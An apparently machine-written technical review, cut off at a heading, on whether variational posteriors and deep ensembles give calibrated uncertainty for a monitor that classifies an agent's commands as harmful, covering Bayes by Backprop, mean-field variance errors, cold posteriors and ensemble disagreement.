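# Do Variational Posteriors over Ensembles of Neural Specialists Give Calibrated Uncertainty for Safety Decisions?

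## What would a posterior over several networks have to tell a safety decision?

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, called weights. Training sets the weights so that the outputs fit a collection of examples. In classification, the network's last step converts raw scores into probabilities that sum to one over the possible classes. People often treat these probabilities as measures of confidence. For example, a system might run a command because a monitor gives it only a 2 percent chance of being harmful. Uncertainty quantification studies when such probabilities can be relied on for decisions and how to get better ones.

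Much of the field relies on using many networks instead of one and tracking how plausible each is given the data. When networks that fit the data about equally well give different answers, the system has a reason to stop or to hand the case to a person, which is called deferral. Most of the examples below concern a monitor that reads each command a software agent is about to run and classifies it as harmful or harmless.

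### From prior to prediction

Bayes' rule describes how evidence should change a belief. In *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Groningen, Valdenegro-Toro (2026) describes a medical test that is right 80 percent of the time, for an infection that 0.1 percent of people have. A positive result raises the chance of infection only to about 0.4 percent, because the belief held before the test (the prior) was so low and the test is only moderately accurate.

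For a neural network the hypothesis is a complete setting of the weights, w, and the evidence is the training data, D:

p(w | D) = p(D | w) × p(w) / p(D)

The prior p(w) is the plausibility of each setting of the weights before any data arrive. It is usually a convenient assumption, such as a bell curve for every weight. The likelihood p(D | w) is the probability that a network with those weights gives to the training labels. Multiplying the two and rescaling gives the posterior p(w | D), the distribution over networks after training. Rescaling means dividing by p(D), which is a sum over every possible setting of the weights. Nobody can compute that sum for a network with millions of weights, so practical methods approximate the posterior.

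A posterior over weights is not yet a forecast about any command. For that one averages the predictions of all the networks, each weighted by its posterior probability. The result is the posterior predictive:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, w) p(w | D) dw

Here x is the new input and y is its class. Software approximates the integral by drawing, say, ten settings of the weights from the posterior, running all ten networks, and averaging their predictions.

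Suppose there are only two candidate networks, A and B, with equal priors. On each of ten training examples, A gave the correct label probability 0.9 and B gave it 0.8. The likelihood ratio is (0.9/0.8)¹⁰, or about 3.2 to 1, so the posterior is 0.765 for A and 0.235 for B. If A gives a new command a 0.9 chance of being harmful and B gives it 0.2, the posterior predictive probability of harm is 0.765 × 0.9 + 0.235 × 0.2, or about 0.74.

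With a hundred such examples instead of ten, the ratio grows to roughly 130,000 to 1, and B has practically no influence on the prediction, even if none of the examples resembled the new command. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) explains that, in general, the posterior concentrates with unlimited data and the uncertainty about the weights vanishes. This is the right behaviour if one of the candidates matches the process that produced the data, but it is much less comforting if none does, which is known as misspecification.

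### Different systems called ensembles

Systems called "ensembles" all combine the outputs of several parts but otherwise have little in common, and a posterior means something different in each.

The simplest case is a deep ensemble, in which several copies of a network are trained separately on the same task from different random starts and the system averages their predictions. Each copy stands in for a draw from the posterior over the network's full set of weights, though whether it is a fair draw is disputed. Gillis and Trappenberg distinguish these "explicit members" from samples from an approximate posterior, but they point out that the same measures of uncertainty apply to both, since each produces a list of predictions.

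Specialists aren't expected to be interchangeable, since one network may do better on database commands and another on network traffic. The simplest way to combine them is to give each a fixed share of the prediction, such as 70 and 30 percent, whatever the input. A posterior over these shares, called mixture weights, describes how uncertain they are given the data. Because the shares are the same for every command, this posterior alone cannot show that one command is more unusual than another.

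A router makes the shares depend on the input. Many large language models now use routers inside their layers, in a design called mixture of experts. *Variational Routing* (Li and Wicker, 2026) describes the steps. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token, the router computes one score per expert, converts the scores into probabilities, and keeps the few experts with the highest probabilities. The layer's output is the sum of those experts' outputs, each multiplied by that expert's probability.

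A posterior can cover the weights of the router and the experts, as with any network, or it can cover the routing decision for the current token. Li and Wicker put it on the routing decision because, they argue, uncertainty about weights affects routing only indirectly, which makes it hard to pick a sensible prior. Their distribution is therefore over which experts suit the token. It doesn't directly measure uncertainty about whether the command is harmful, since different experts might well lead to the same answer.

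In the remaining arrangement, the members share a large frozen model and differ only in their adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained on top of it. In the common low-rank version, the frozen matrix W₀ becomes W₀ + BA, where B and A are thin matrices. For a square layer 4,096 units wide, a rank-8 adapter has 65,536 weights, compared with 16.8 million in the frozen matrix. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for such methods, defines the posterior over the adapter's weights alone and averages predictions with W₀ held fixed. Its version of a deep ensemble is ten adapters trained from different random seeds.

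This makes a posterior computationally feasible for a model with billions of weights. However, *Robust Langevin Sampling under State-Dependent Heavy-Tailed Noise with Applications to LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that these methods represent uncertainty only in the added parameters. If the base model learned a mistake in its original training and the small adapters do not correct it, all ten members will repeat it.

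### Splitting the uncertainty

Whatever the arrangement, a decision rule usually wants the list of predictions boiled down to one or two numbers. The standard choice is entropy. For class probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on it is

H(p) = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. For two classes it runs from 0, when one class has all the probability, to ln 2 = 0.693, when the two are level.

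Predictive entropy is the entropy of the averaged prediction. It splits exactly into two parts:

predictive entropy = average entropy of the members + disagreement

Disagreement is thus what remains after subtracting the members' average entropy. This quantity, called mutual information, measures how much one would learn about the predicted class by knowing which member made the prediction. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) notes that it is never negative.

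Three pairs of networks show what the split can and cannot detect. The first column gives the probability each network assigns to a command being harmful.

| Members | Averaged prediction | Predictive entropy | Average member entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.99 and 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

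The top two rows have the same averaged prediction and the same predictive entropy, but for different reasons. Networks at 0.99 and 0.01 contradict each other, and more training data might settle which is right. Two networks at 0.5 agree that both outcomes are equally likely. In the bottom row both numbers are close to their minimum. They would be just as low if the command were harmless and both networks were wrong, because they are computed only from the networks' predictions. Disagreement can therefore reveal an error only when the networks don't share it.

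Researchers commonly call the average member entropy "aleatoric" uncertainty, meaning noise in the world, and the disagreement "epistemic" uncertainty, meaning ignorance that more data could remove. Gillis and Trappenberg, however, call the split a modelling convention, because the same variability can count as either kind depending on the chosen class of models and features. *Position* (2026) argues that the decomposition holds for any approximate posterior, but that reading the disagreement term as ignorance assumes that the family of models can represent the true process.

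*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) lists several desirable properties of a measure of ignorance that mutual information lacks, such as being largest under complete ignorance. Suppose the members' probabilities of harm are spread evenly from 0 to 1, a natural way to represent complete ignorance. Mutual information is then 0.193 nats. If half the members are instead at 0 and the other half at 1, it is 0.693 nats, more than three times as much.

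Disagreement is also a coarse measure when the ensemble has few members. Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, prove that it cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of classes or of the number of members, whichever is smaller. They also work out which values a finite ensemble can reach. For example, with two classes and five members that are each completely certain, disagreement can only be 0 (all agree), 0.500 (four against one) or 0.673 (three against two).

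In image classifiers with about 4 to 41 million weights, Christensen and colleagues found that disagreement made up a smaller share of predictive entropy as the networks grew, falling to about 20 percent in the largest. Accuracy and the detection of unfamiliar images both improved over the same range, so the shrinkage did not make the score useless there. But a cut-off on disagreement tuned on a small model would probably not work the same way on a large one.

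### Calibration is one test and ranking is another

A monitor is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, 80 percent of the predictions it makes with 80 percent confidence are right. Valdenegro-Toro stresses that calibration is a property of a set of predictions and has no meaning for a single one. Overconfidence, where confidence is higher than accuracy, is more dangerous than underconfidence, where confidence is lower than accuracy.

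The usual summary of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). It groups predictions into bins by confidence and averages the absolute gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by the bin's share of the predictions. Suppose a monitor makes 100 predictions, 60 with confidence 0.9 and 40 with confidence 0.6. If 48 of the first group and 26 of the second are right, the accuracies are 0.8 and 0.65, and the ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

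A low ECE is weak evidence that a system has a good posterior, because a system can get a low ECE without one. Valdenegro-Toro gives the degenerate case of a classifier that is right 90 percent of the time and assigns a confidence of 0.9 to every answer. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence carries no information about which answers are wrong. A less artificial example is temperature scaling, which divides all the raw scores by one constant fitted on held-out data. Samplawski and colleagues found that it often matched elaborate Bayesian adapters on calibration.

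A separate metric, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), measures ranking. It is the chance that a score places a randomly chosen unfamiliar input above a randomly chosen familiar one, with ties counting half. An unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution, input comes from a different distribution than the training data. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so if all scores lie between 0 and 1, squaring them would leave it unchanged but could ruin their calibration.

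The converse gap is the one that matters for safety, because a monitor can be calibrated on familiar commands and still fail to flag unfamiliar ones. Suppose a monitor gives half of all familiar commands a confidence of 0.99 and is right on 99 percent of them, and gives the other half 0.70 and is right on 70 percent. Its ECE on familiar commands is zero, and its confidence distinguishes the commands it handles more reliably from the rest. If a new kind of command looks routine, the monitor may give every command of that kind 0.99 as well. With one minus the confidence as the alarm score, each unfamiliar command then ties with half of the familiar ones and ranks below the other half. The AUROC is 0.25, worse than the 0.5 expected from chance. Further checks on familiar data would not reveal this failure, because the ECE computed there includes no commands of the new kind.

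Something similar happens in a real model. Li and Wicker replaced the ordinary router of Granite, a small mixture-of-experts language model from IBM, with their variational one. The ECE on a multiple-choice question set fell from 0.252 to 0.015, but the AUROC for detecting questions from other datasets by the router's entropy rose only from 0.652 to 0.659. The comparison is imperfect because the ECE concerns confidence in the answers, while the AUROC concerns the choice of experts. Another signal from the same router also detected these questions better, with an AUROC of 0.749.

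Recalibration can even make uncertainty estimates worse. *When Active Learning Fails* (2025) compared estimates on three tasks before and after calibration on familiar data, and found that the uncalibrated estimates better captured the errors on unfamiliar data.

### What the decision asks for

A safety decision may require a correct probability of harm. Anyone weighing the damage from a bad command against the loss from blocking a good one needs that probability, because a risk of 1 in 1,000 and a risk of 1 in 50 can call for opposite choices. The posterior predictive is meant to supply it, and calibration is the relevant test. However, the ECE can hide large errors on a small share of predictions. If 1 percent of a monitor's predictions are off by 50 percentage points, they add only 0.005 to the ECE, yet they may be the predictions for exactly the commands that do the damage.

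A safety decision may instead need a ranking of risky cases. A team that can review only fifty of ten thousand commands a day needs the fifty riskiest at the top of the list, and their exact scores hardly matter. A sensible ranking would need the probability of harm as well as predictive entropy, because entropy measures only uncertainty. A command with a 0.99 chance of being harmful has the same entropy, 0.056 nats, as one with a 0.01 chance.

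Most of the interest in posteriors comes from the need to detect unfamiliar inputs. *Improving the Clinical Generalizability of Machine Learning-Based Alzheimer's Disease Detection Across Domains* (2026), a review of diagnostic models, says that a useful model must separate the diagnostic classes, give reliable probabilities and recognise cases outside its competence. The studies it covers report accuracy and similar scores far more often than any measure of reliability. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that detecting an unfamiliar input is not the same as answering correctly on it, so a system that flags a case still needs somewhere safe to send it.

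Disagreement between networks is a natural but fallible alarm. Networks that fit the same data have no obvious reason to agree far away from it, but they can, as the pair at 0.99 and 0.99 shows. Even uncertainty scores that do well overall miss some inputs. Valdenegro-Toro trained a network on handwritten digits and used predictive entropy to detect pictures of clothing. The AUROC was 0.97, but some of the clothes still received very low entropy, even though this contrast is about as easy as any in the field. One could train a separate detector on examples of unfamiliar inputs, but Valdenegro-Toro warns that such a detector tends to fail on other kinds of unfamiliar input. An AUROC measured on digits and clothing doesn't establish how well the score would work on other inputs, and safety engineers worry mostly about inputs that nobody has collected yet.

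## How does variational inference approximate a posterior, and is its spread too small?

Variational inference approximates an intractable posterior with a simpler distribution, found by optimisation. One chooses a family of simple distributions q(w) and a measure of distance to the posterior, then adjusts q by gradient descent until the distance stops falling. The usual family, the mean-field approximation, gives each weight its own independent Gaussian. Li and Wicker's variational router applies variational inference to the choice of experts instead of the weights.

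Statisticians have long warned that the mean-field approximation has too little spread. They are right about the weights, but whether the predictions have too little spread depends on the input. In linear regression, where we can calculate everything exactly, mean-field predictions are on average too uncertain on data like the training data and too confident in other directions.

### The evidence lower bound

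The measure of distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(q ‖ p) = E_q[ln q(w) − ln p(w)]

E_q means the average over weights drawn from q. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. It also depends on the order of q and p. Variational inference uses the version with the approximation q first, which is called the reverse KL divergence.

Minimising the distance to the posterior looks impossible at first, because the posterior contains p(D), the sum that nobody can compute. The way round this starts from Bayes' rule in logarithms:

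ln p(D) = ln p(D | w) + ln p(w) − ln p(w | D)

This holds for every w, so it also holds on average over q. Adding and subtracting ln q(w) gives

ln p(D) = { E_q[ln p(D | w)] − KL(q ‖ p(w)) } + KL(q ‖ p(w | D))

The part in braces is the evidence lower bound (ELBO). Statisticians call p(D) the evidence, and the bound can never exceed its logarithm because the last term is never negative. The left side does not depend on q, so raising the bound lowers the distance to the posterior by the same amount. The bound contains only the likelihood and the prior, which software can evaluate.

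The first term of the bound is higher when networks drawn from q fit the training data better. The second is a penalty for moving q away from the prior. If the prior for a weight is a standard bell curve (mean 0, variance 1) and q gives it mean μ and variance σ², its penalty is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). This is zero when q matches the prior. Narrowing the standard deviation to 0.1 raises the penalty to 1.81 nats, and moving the mean to 1 adds another 0.5. Training will therefore make these changes only if they improve the fit term by more than they increase the penalty.

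### Training step by step

Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, turned the bound into a training method that they called Bayes by Backprop. Ordinary training stores one number per weight. Here the software stores two, a mean μ and a number ρ that sets the standard deviation through σ = ln(1 + e^ρ), which keeps σ positive. With a standard bell curve as the prior, one training step goes like this:

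1. Draw a random number ε for each weight from a standard bell curve.
2. Set each weight to w = μ + σε. The network is now one random draw from q.
3. Run the network on training examples and compute the slope g of the loss, −ln p(D | w), for each weight. This is ordinary backpropagation.
4. Add the slope of the penalty. The total is g + μ for the mean and gε + σ − 1/σ for the standard deviation.
5. Move μ and σ (by way of ρ) a small step against these slopes.

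If a weight has mean μ = 0.5 and standard deviation σ = 0.2, a draw of ε = 1.5 sets it to 0.5 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.8. If the loss there has slope 2, the total slope is 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 for the mean and 3 + 0.2 − 5 = −1.8 for the standard deviation. The step therefore lowers the mean and widens the spread a little. The next step uses a new ε.

Blundell and colleagues estimated the penalty from the same random draw instead of using a formula, so they could use priors for which the penalty has no convenient formula, such as a mixture of a wide and a narrow bell curve. The penalty applies once to the whole dataset, so if training splits the data into M batches, each batch carries a share of it, usually 1/M. Blundell and colleagues describe the method as training an infinite ensemble with about twice the parameters of a single network.

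Over many steps, the two opposing parts of the slope for σ come to balance. Around the bottom of a valley in the loss, the slope g tends to have the same sign as ε, so the product gε is positive on average and pushes σ down, more strongly in a steeper valley. The term −1/σ pushes σ up. If the valley is a parabola, they balance when σ² equals one divided by the combined curvature of the loss and penalty along that weight's own axis. This curvature is measured with the other weights held fixed, which causes the under-dispersion.

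### Two correlated weights

Suppose a simple monitor gives each command a harm score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ is how many files the command touches and x₂ is how much privilege it requires, both relative to the average command. In the training data, x₁ always equals x₂, so the data determine the sum of the weights quite well but contain no information about their difference.

Suppose two weights, w₁ and w₂, each have a prior variance of 1.9, and the data reduce the variance of their sum to 0.2. In the exact posterior, each weight then has variance 1 and their correlation is −0.9, so if w₁ is higher than expected, w₂ is probably lower than expected. Plotted with one weight on each axis, the posterior is a long, thin diagonal ellipse.

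The mean-field family contains only ellipses aligned with the axes. The posterior's ellipse is narrow along the w₁ axis when w₂ is held fixed, with a variance of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. The mean-field approximation gives each weight this variance, which is the uncertainty about w₁ that would remain if w₂ were known.

One might expect the optimiser to choose the true variance of 1 for each weight, since that describes each weight correctly on its own. However, reverse KL averages over q, so the cost is high wherever q has probability and the posterior has almost none. A round distribution with variance 1 would put much of its probability outside the thin ellipse, at a distance of 3.43 nats from the posterior. With variance 0.19 the distance is 0.83. The long ends of the ellipse that q then misses add little to the cost, because q rarely draws from them. (Swapping the two distributions in the divergence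 would give variance 1, but that version requires averages over the posterior, which are what one can't compute.)

In *Frequentist Consistency of Variational Bayes*, Wang and Blei (2018) give a general result for models with a fixed number of parameters and a growing amount of data. Under standard conditions, the exact posterior approaches a bell curve, as classical theory predicts. Wang and Blei proved that the mean-field approximation also approaches a bell curve and concentrates on the true parameters, but with a diagonal covariance matrix. Each variance is one divided by the matching diagonal entry of the exact posterior's inverse covariance matrix. In the example that entry is 1/0.19, so the variance is 0.19. In the limit, the approximation never has more entropy than the exact posterior, and it has less whenever the weights are correlated.

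Wang and Blei describe mean-field in their introduction as recovering the "marginal variance", the variance of each parameter on its own. But their lemma concerns the inverse matrix, and the marginal variance in the example is 1, not 0.19. A 95 percent interval for w₁ based on a variance of 0.19 would contain the true value only about 61 percent of the time.

The theorem does not apply directly to a modern network. It assumes that the number of parameters stays fixed as the data grow, but large networks often have more weights than training examples. It also concerns the parameters, while a safety decision depends on predictions.

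### Too uncertain on familiar inputs

For the input (1, 1), which lies where the training data are, the exact posterior covariance gives the harm score a variance of 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.9 = 0.2. Mean-field ignores the correlation and gives 0.19 + 0.19 = 0.38. For (1, −1), a command that touches more files than average but requests less privilege, the exact variance is 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.9 = 3.8, and mean-field again gives 0.38.

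| Input | Variance before training | Exact posterior | Mean-field | Mean-field ÷ exact | True coverage of its 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), familiar | 3.8 | 0.2 | 0.38 | 1.9 | 99% |
| (1, −1), unfamiliar | 3.8 | 3.8 | 0.38 | 0.1 | 46% |

The second row shows the dangerous case. No training command gave any information about the difference between the weights, so the exact posterior leaves the uncertainty about it at 3.8, its value before training, but the mean-field approximation reduces that uncertainty tenfold.

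Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*, proved that this pattern is general in linear regression. The two ratios in the table, 1.9 and 0.1, average to exactly 1, and so do the ratios along the principal axes of the exact posterior for any number of weights. Odgers and colleagues say they have no intuitive explanation for this, but the algebra is short. Mean-field inference chooses each variance so that multiplying it by the matching diagonal entry of the posterior's inverse covariance matrix gives 1. With P weights, these products sum to P. This sum is the trace of a matrix, so it is the same along any set of perpendicular axes. Along the posterior's principal axes, it equals the sum of the ratios, so the ratios average to 1. If the approximation is too narrow along some of these axes, it must therefore be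 too wide along others.

Their main theorem shows that if the prior has the same variance in every direction, the mean-field variance averaged over the training inputs is never below the exact average. The excess equals the total variance missing from the weights, multiplied by a positive constant. The shrinkage that Wang and Blei describe and the excess variance on the training inputs therefore come from the same error. At individual training inputs, the mean-field variance can still be too small. For test inputs spread evenly over all directions, the traditional warning holds, and mean-field is too confident on average.

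The excess can be much greater in large models. Suppose the monitor has 1,024 features that all move together in training, with the same prior and the same information about their common direction. For an input in that direction with the same length as (1, 1), the exact variance is still 0.2, but the mean-field variance is 3.73, close to the 3.8 before training. This happens because each mean-field variance is a harmonic mean of the exact variances along the principal axes, and 1,023 of the 1,024 axes still have their prior variance. Odgers and colleagues show that as the number of weights goes to infinity, the approximation in this setting does not reduce the variance at all.

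### Cooling and warming

One possible repair is to change the posterior's temperature T, which means raising the posterior to the power 1/T and renormalizing it. A temperature of 1 gives the ordinary Bayesian posterior, a lower one makes it sharper ("cold"), and a higher one makes it more diffuse ("warm"). In linear regression, changing the temperature doesn't affect the mean-field means but multiplies every variance by T.

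A temperature of 0.2/0.38, or about 0.53, makes the mean-field variance exactly right on the familiar input. The unfamiliar input needs a temperature of 3.8/0.38, or 10, so no single temperature corrects the variance on both. In the version with 1,024 weights, the familiar direction needs a temperature of about 0.05, while the unfamiliar directions need almost no correction.

Odgers and colleagues looked for the same pattern in standard regression datasets. They passed the inputs through 500 fixed bump-shaped functions, fitted a linear model on top, and built an unfamiliar test set by sorting the data on one feature and holding out one end. They then searched for the temperature that brought mean-field predictions closest to the exact ones. This temperature was below 1 on training data and familiar test data by every measure of closeness they tried. It was always higher on the unfamiliar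 data, and often above 1.

However, temperature cannot correct a wrong ranking of variances. Mean-field gives (1, 1) and (1, −1) the same variance, while their variances under the exact posterior differ by a factor of 19. Multiplying both mean-field variances by T leaves them equal, so an alarm based on them could not separate the unfamiliar command from the familiar one at any temperature. The variances are exactly equal because the example is symmetric. With less symmetric data, mean-field would preserve some of the correct order, but temperature would still not improve the ranking.

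### How far this carries to deep networks

The theorems assume a linear model, Gaussian noise of known size, and a correct prior, which for the main result must also be equally wide in all directions. They compare the mean-field approximation with the exact posterior, which is the right standard only because the model is correct. A deep network meets none of these conditions. Its posterior is not a single bell curve, and its designers choose the prior mostly for convenience.

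There are still reasons to expect a similar effect. The effect is strongest when the data tightly constrain a few directions in weight space and leave most of the others open, and researchers have observed this kind of loss surface in deep networks. Odgers and colleagues also used a modern mean-field optimiser to train two small two-layer networks, one of width 16 and the other of width 512, on a one-dimensional wave. Both fitted the data reasonably well, but the larger network was markedly less certain where it had data. They call this result preliminary, and a single curve is very little evidence.

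In neural networks, there is stronger evidence for overconfidence. Foong and colleagues proved in 2020 that a mean-field network with one hidden layer of ReLU units (units that output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged) cannot be very uncertain between two regions where it is certain. Such a network would give a confident score to an unfamiliar command that falls between two familiar kinds. The proof does not extend to deeper networks.

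### Very wide networks

Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues (2022) proved a more drastic failure in *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data*. As the hidden layers get wider, the predictions of the best mean-field approximation converge to those of the prior, even though the exact posterior of the same network fits the data.

The result requires a fully connected network, a fixed dataset, Gaussian noise of constant size, and an activation function (the function each unit applies to its summed input) that is odd and has a bounded slope. A function is odd if flipping the sign of its input flips the sign of its output, as with the hyperbolic tangent (tanh). A more general version of the result also covers the sigmoid, which is odd apart from an added constant.

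The prior is itself a member of the mean-field family, so the best approximation must have an ELBO at least as high as the prior's. Because no network can fit the data better than perfectly, this limits the KL penalty to a maximum that does not grow with the network's width. The penalty includes half the square of every weight's mean, so the squared means across the whole network must add up to less than a fixed amount. The network divides the sum over its M hidden units by √M to keep predictions in the same range at any width. In a network with one hidden layer, the average prediction can therefore differ from the prior's average, which is zero, by at most a constant times KL/√M. Making the network a hundred times wider reduces this limit tenfold.

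Oddness matters because an odd unit with weights centred on zero outputs zero on average, whereas a ReLU unit has a positive average output that depends on the input. In a ReLU network, moving the mean of each output weight by 1/√M therefore changes the prediction by a fixed amount and adds only half a nat to the KL divergence in total, however wide the network is. Coker and colleagues used this to construct a dataset on which wide ReLU networks do not revert to the prior. A year earlier, in *Wide Mean-Field Variational Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data*, Coker, Pan and Doshi-Velez (2021) had concluded from experiments that wide ReLU networks ignore the data too. The counterexample shows that this is not true in general. Still, in the 2022 experiments the fit got worse with width on every dataset for both odd and ReLU activations, although it was unclear whether the ReLU networks were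 converging to the prior.

For a network with one hidden layer, the proof only applies when the width is much larger than the square of the number of training examples, so a thousand examples would require far more than a million units. In practice, the collapse can happen at much smaller widths. In a test with two training points, at −1 and +1, the average prediction of a tanh-like network was within about 0.01 of the prior's once the width passed a thousand.

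A monitor in this condition is too uncertain rather than overconfident. Its uncertainty is high for everything, including the commands it trained on, so that uncertainty is useless for deciding what to send to a person.

### Symmetries among the weights

Many settings of a network's weights compute the same function. Swapping two hidden units along with their connections leaves the function unchanged, so a layer of 100 units has 100! equivalent arrangements, roughly 10¹⁵⁸. With an odd activation, flipping the signs of all the weights into and out of a unit also preserves the function. With ReLU, so does doubling a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones. The posterior contains a copy of every good solution for each of these changes, and a single bell curve cannot represent them all.

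Covering only one copy should hardly matter for prediction, since all the copies give the same answers. *On the detrimental effect of invariances in the likelihood for variational inference* (Kurle, Herbrich and colleagues, 2022) shows why it matters for training by comparing a mean-field approximation that covers one copy with a mixture that covers all of them. Under certain conditions, which hold for swaps of units, the two fit the training data equally well on average, but the mean-field approximation has a lower ELBO. The difference in ELBO, called the invariance gap, is the KL divergence between the two approximations. For 100! well-separated copies, it is the logarithm of 100!, or about 364 nats.

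The penalty from this gap shrinks to zero if the approximation reverts to the prior, where all the copies coincide, so the training objective pulls the approximation towards the prior. A constant penalty would do no harm, because it would not change which approximation is best.

The two-weight example also has this kind of symmetry. Adding 1 to w₁ and subtracting 1 from w₂ leaves every score on the training data unchanged. A mean-field approximation with variance 0.1 for each weight would give the correct predictive variance, 0.2, for the familiar input (1, 1). But its distance from the posterior is 1.00 nat, compared with 0.83 for a variance of 0.19 per weight, so training leads to 0.19 and a worse prediction. In a larger linear model of this type, Kurle and colleagues found that the gap at the correct solution grows in proportion to the number of weights, and that the ordinary mean-field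 solution collapses to the prior. Correcting the objective for the gap restored the right predictions on inputs like the training data. The correction would not help with the unfamiliar input, where a variance of 0.1 per weight gives a predictive variance of 0.2 instead of the correct 3.8.

They have no efficient way to compute the gap for a real network, but their analysis does resolve an apparent contradiction. Farquhar and colleagues proved in 2020 that, with at least two hidden layers, mean-field distributions can approximate any posterior over predictions arbitrarily closely. Good approximations therefore exist within the family, but optimizing the standard objective is not guaranteed to find them.

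In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) directly examined the posterior of a 20-layer image classifier using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but very accurate sampling method. This took as much computation as over 60 million ordinary passes through the training data. In a two-dimensional slice through the space of weights, three samples from a single run lay in what looked like three separate peaks. A method that fits one bell curve around one solution would miss most of this region.

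### Cold posteriors

Practitioners were cooling their posteriors, which means setting the temperature T below 1, well before anyone had a theory of why it should help. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020) studied the practice in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, using sampling instead of variational inference. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, predictions at T = 1 were worse than those of a single network trained normally. Accuracy improved clearly below T = 0.1, and the gain persisted down to T = 0.0001. A film-review classifier did best at temperatures between roughly 0.01 and 0.2.

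Bayesian theory would not predict this result. Cooling to T = 0.01 is equivalent to counting every training example a hundred times and changing the prior to match, which should make predictions worse if the model is right and the inference is accurate. Wenzel and colleagues confirmed that T = 1 was best on artificial data generated from the model itself. They also found signs of the effect throughout the variational literature, where researchers had often multiplied the KL penalty by a factor well below 1, in one case 0.00001.

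One explanation for the effect is data augmentation, which means training on flipped and shifted copies of each image. Izmailov and colleagues reran the code of Wenzel and colleagues without augmentation, and the effect disappeared. With their own more accurate sampler, T = 1 outperformed ordinary training on both tasks. But Nabarro and colleagues found in 2022 that the effect can persist when augmentation is properly built into the Bayesian model, so augmentation probably doesn't fully explain the effect.

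Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020) offer another explanation in *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty*. They argue that the usual priors assume far too much noise in the labels of benchmarks such as CIFAR-10, which are so clean that asking someone to label the same picture again would teach us almost nothing. On this view, a cold posterior reflects the low noise better than the standard one, so cooling corrects a wrong assumption in the model. Other researchers attribute the effect to the prior over the weights. Fortuin and colleagues (2022), again using a sampling method, reported that priors with heavier tails weakened the effect.

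Odgers and colleagues identify the mean-field approximation itself as another reason cooling helps. Their linear model has the correct prior and noise and uses no data augmentation, yet cooling still helps on familiar data because the mean-field posterior has too much predictive variance there. They do not dispute the other reasons.

The most recent comparison gives this last explanation some support. In *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026) trained image classifiers on three standard datasets, using several approximation methods, four kinds of prior and temperatures from 1 down to 0.0000001. The cold posterior effect was pronounced for both mean-field methods. It was weaker for ensembles of networks trained together with a force that pushes them apart, and weakest when that force acted on the weights rather than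 the predictions. The kind of prior made hardly any difference. Data augmentation cannot explain the effect in the mean-field networks because none was used, and a bad prior or noise model would presumably have affected the ensembles too. The test was modest, with three runs per setting, little tuning, and settings chosen for accuracy rather than good uncertainty. The mean-field methods also performed worst overall, even at their best temperatures.

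Several errors probably push these results in the same direction, contributing different amounts in different methods. I would not attribute the results to the mean-field approximation alone, because the sampling experiments did not use it.

For a safety decision, the cause matters less than how one sets the temperature. Researchers usually try several values and keep the one that predicts best on held-out data. *Temperature Optimization for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2024) replaces this compute-heavy search with a method that finds the temperature by maximising a likelihood function. *Priors Matter* (2025) found that lower temperatures also went with better performance on a set of small video games for agents that learn from rewards, even though such agents rely on their uncertainty to decide what to explore. Izmailov and colleagues found that cooling also made their sampled networks considerably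 more accurate on images with added noise, but accuracy on degraded images is a different goal from knowing when to stop.

If held-out data resemble the training data, tuning the temperature on them can make the variance for unfamiliar commands even more understated. In the two-weight example, tuning on familiar commands gives a temperature of about 0.53, which corrects the variance for (1, 1) but reduces the variance for (1, −1) from 0.38 to 0.2. The exact value is 3.8, so the monitor now understates the variance for the unfamiliar command by a factor of 19 instead of 10.

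## Are deep ensembles a posterior, and what does their disagreement measure?

Deep ensembles are the main alternative to variational inference, and they don't define an explicit distribution over weights. Researchers still dispute whether they count as an approximate posterior. In the most thorough comparison so far, their predictions were closer to those of the exact posterior than mean-field predictions were. But the spread among the members has no guaranteed relation to the spread of the posterior. In large networks, it seems mostly to measure how much the prediction would change if the network were bigger.

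### The recipe

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed deep ensembles as a simple substitute for Bayesian neural networks, which required big changes to training and a lot of computation. The members of an ensemble differ only in their random starting weights and the random order in which they see the training examples, and the ensemble averages their predicted probabilities.

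Every member trains on all the data. Older ensemble methods often gave each member a different random sample of the examples, but with neural networks, random initial weights and the random order of training examples produce enough variety. The members never interact, so they can train in parallel. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues reported uncertainty estimates as good as or better than those of approximate Bayesian networks.

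### The case for calling it Bayesian

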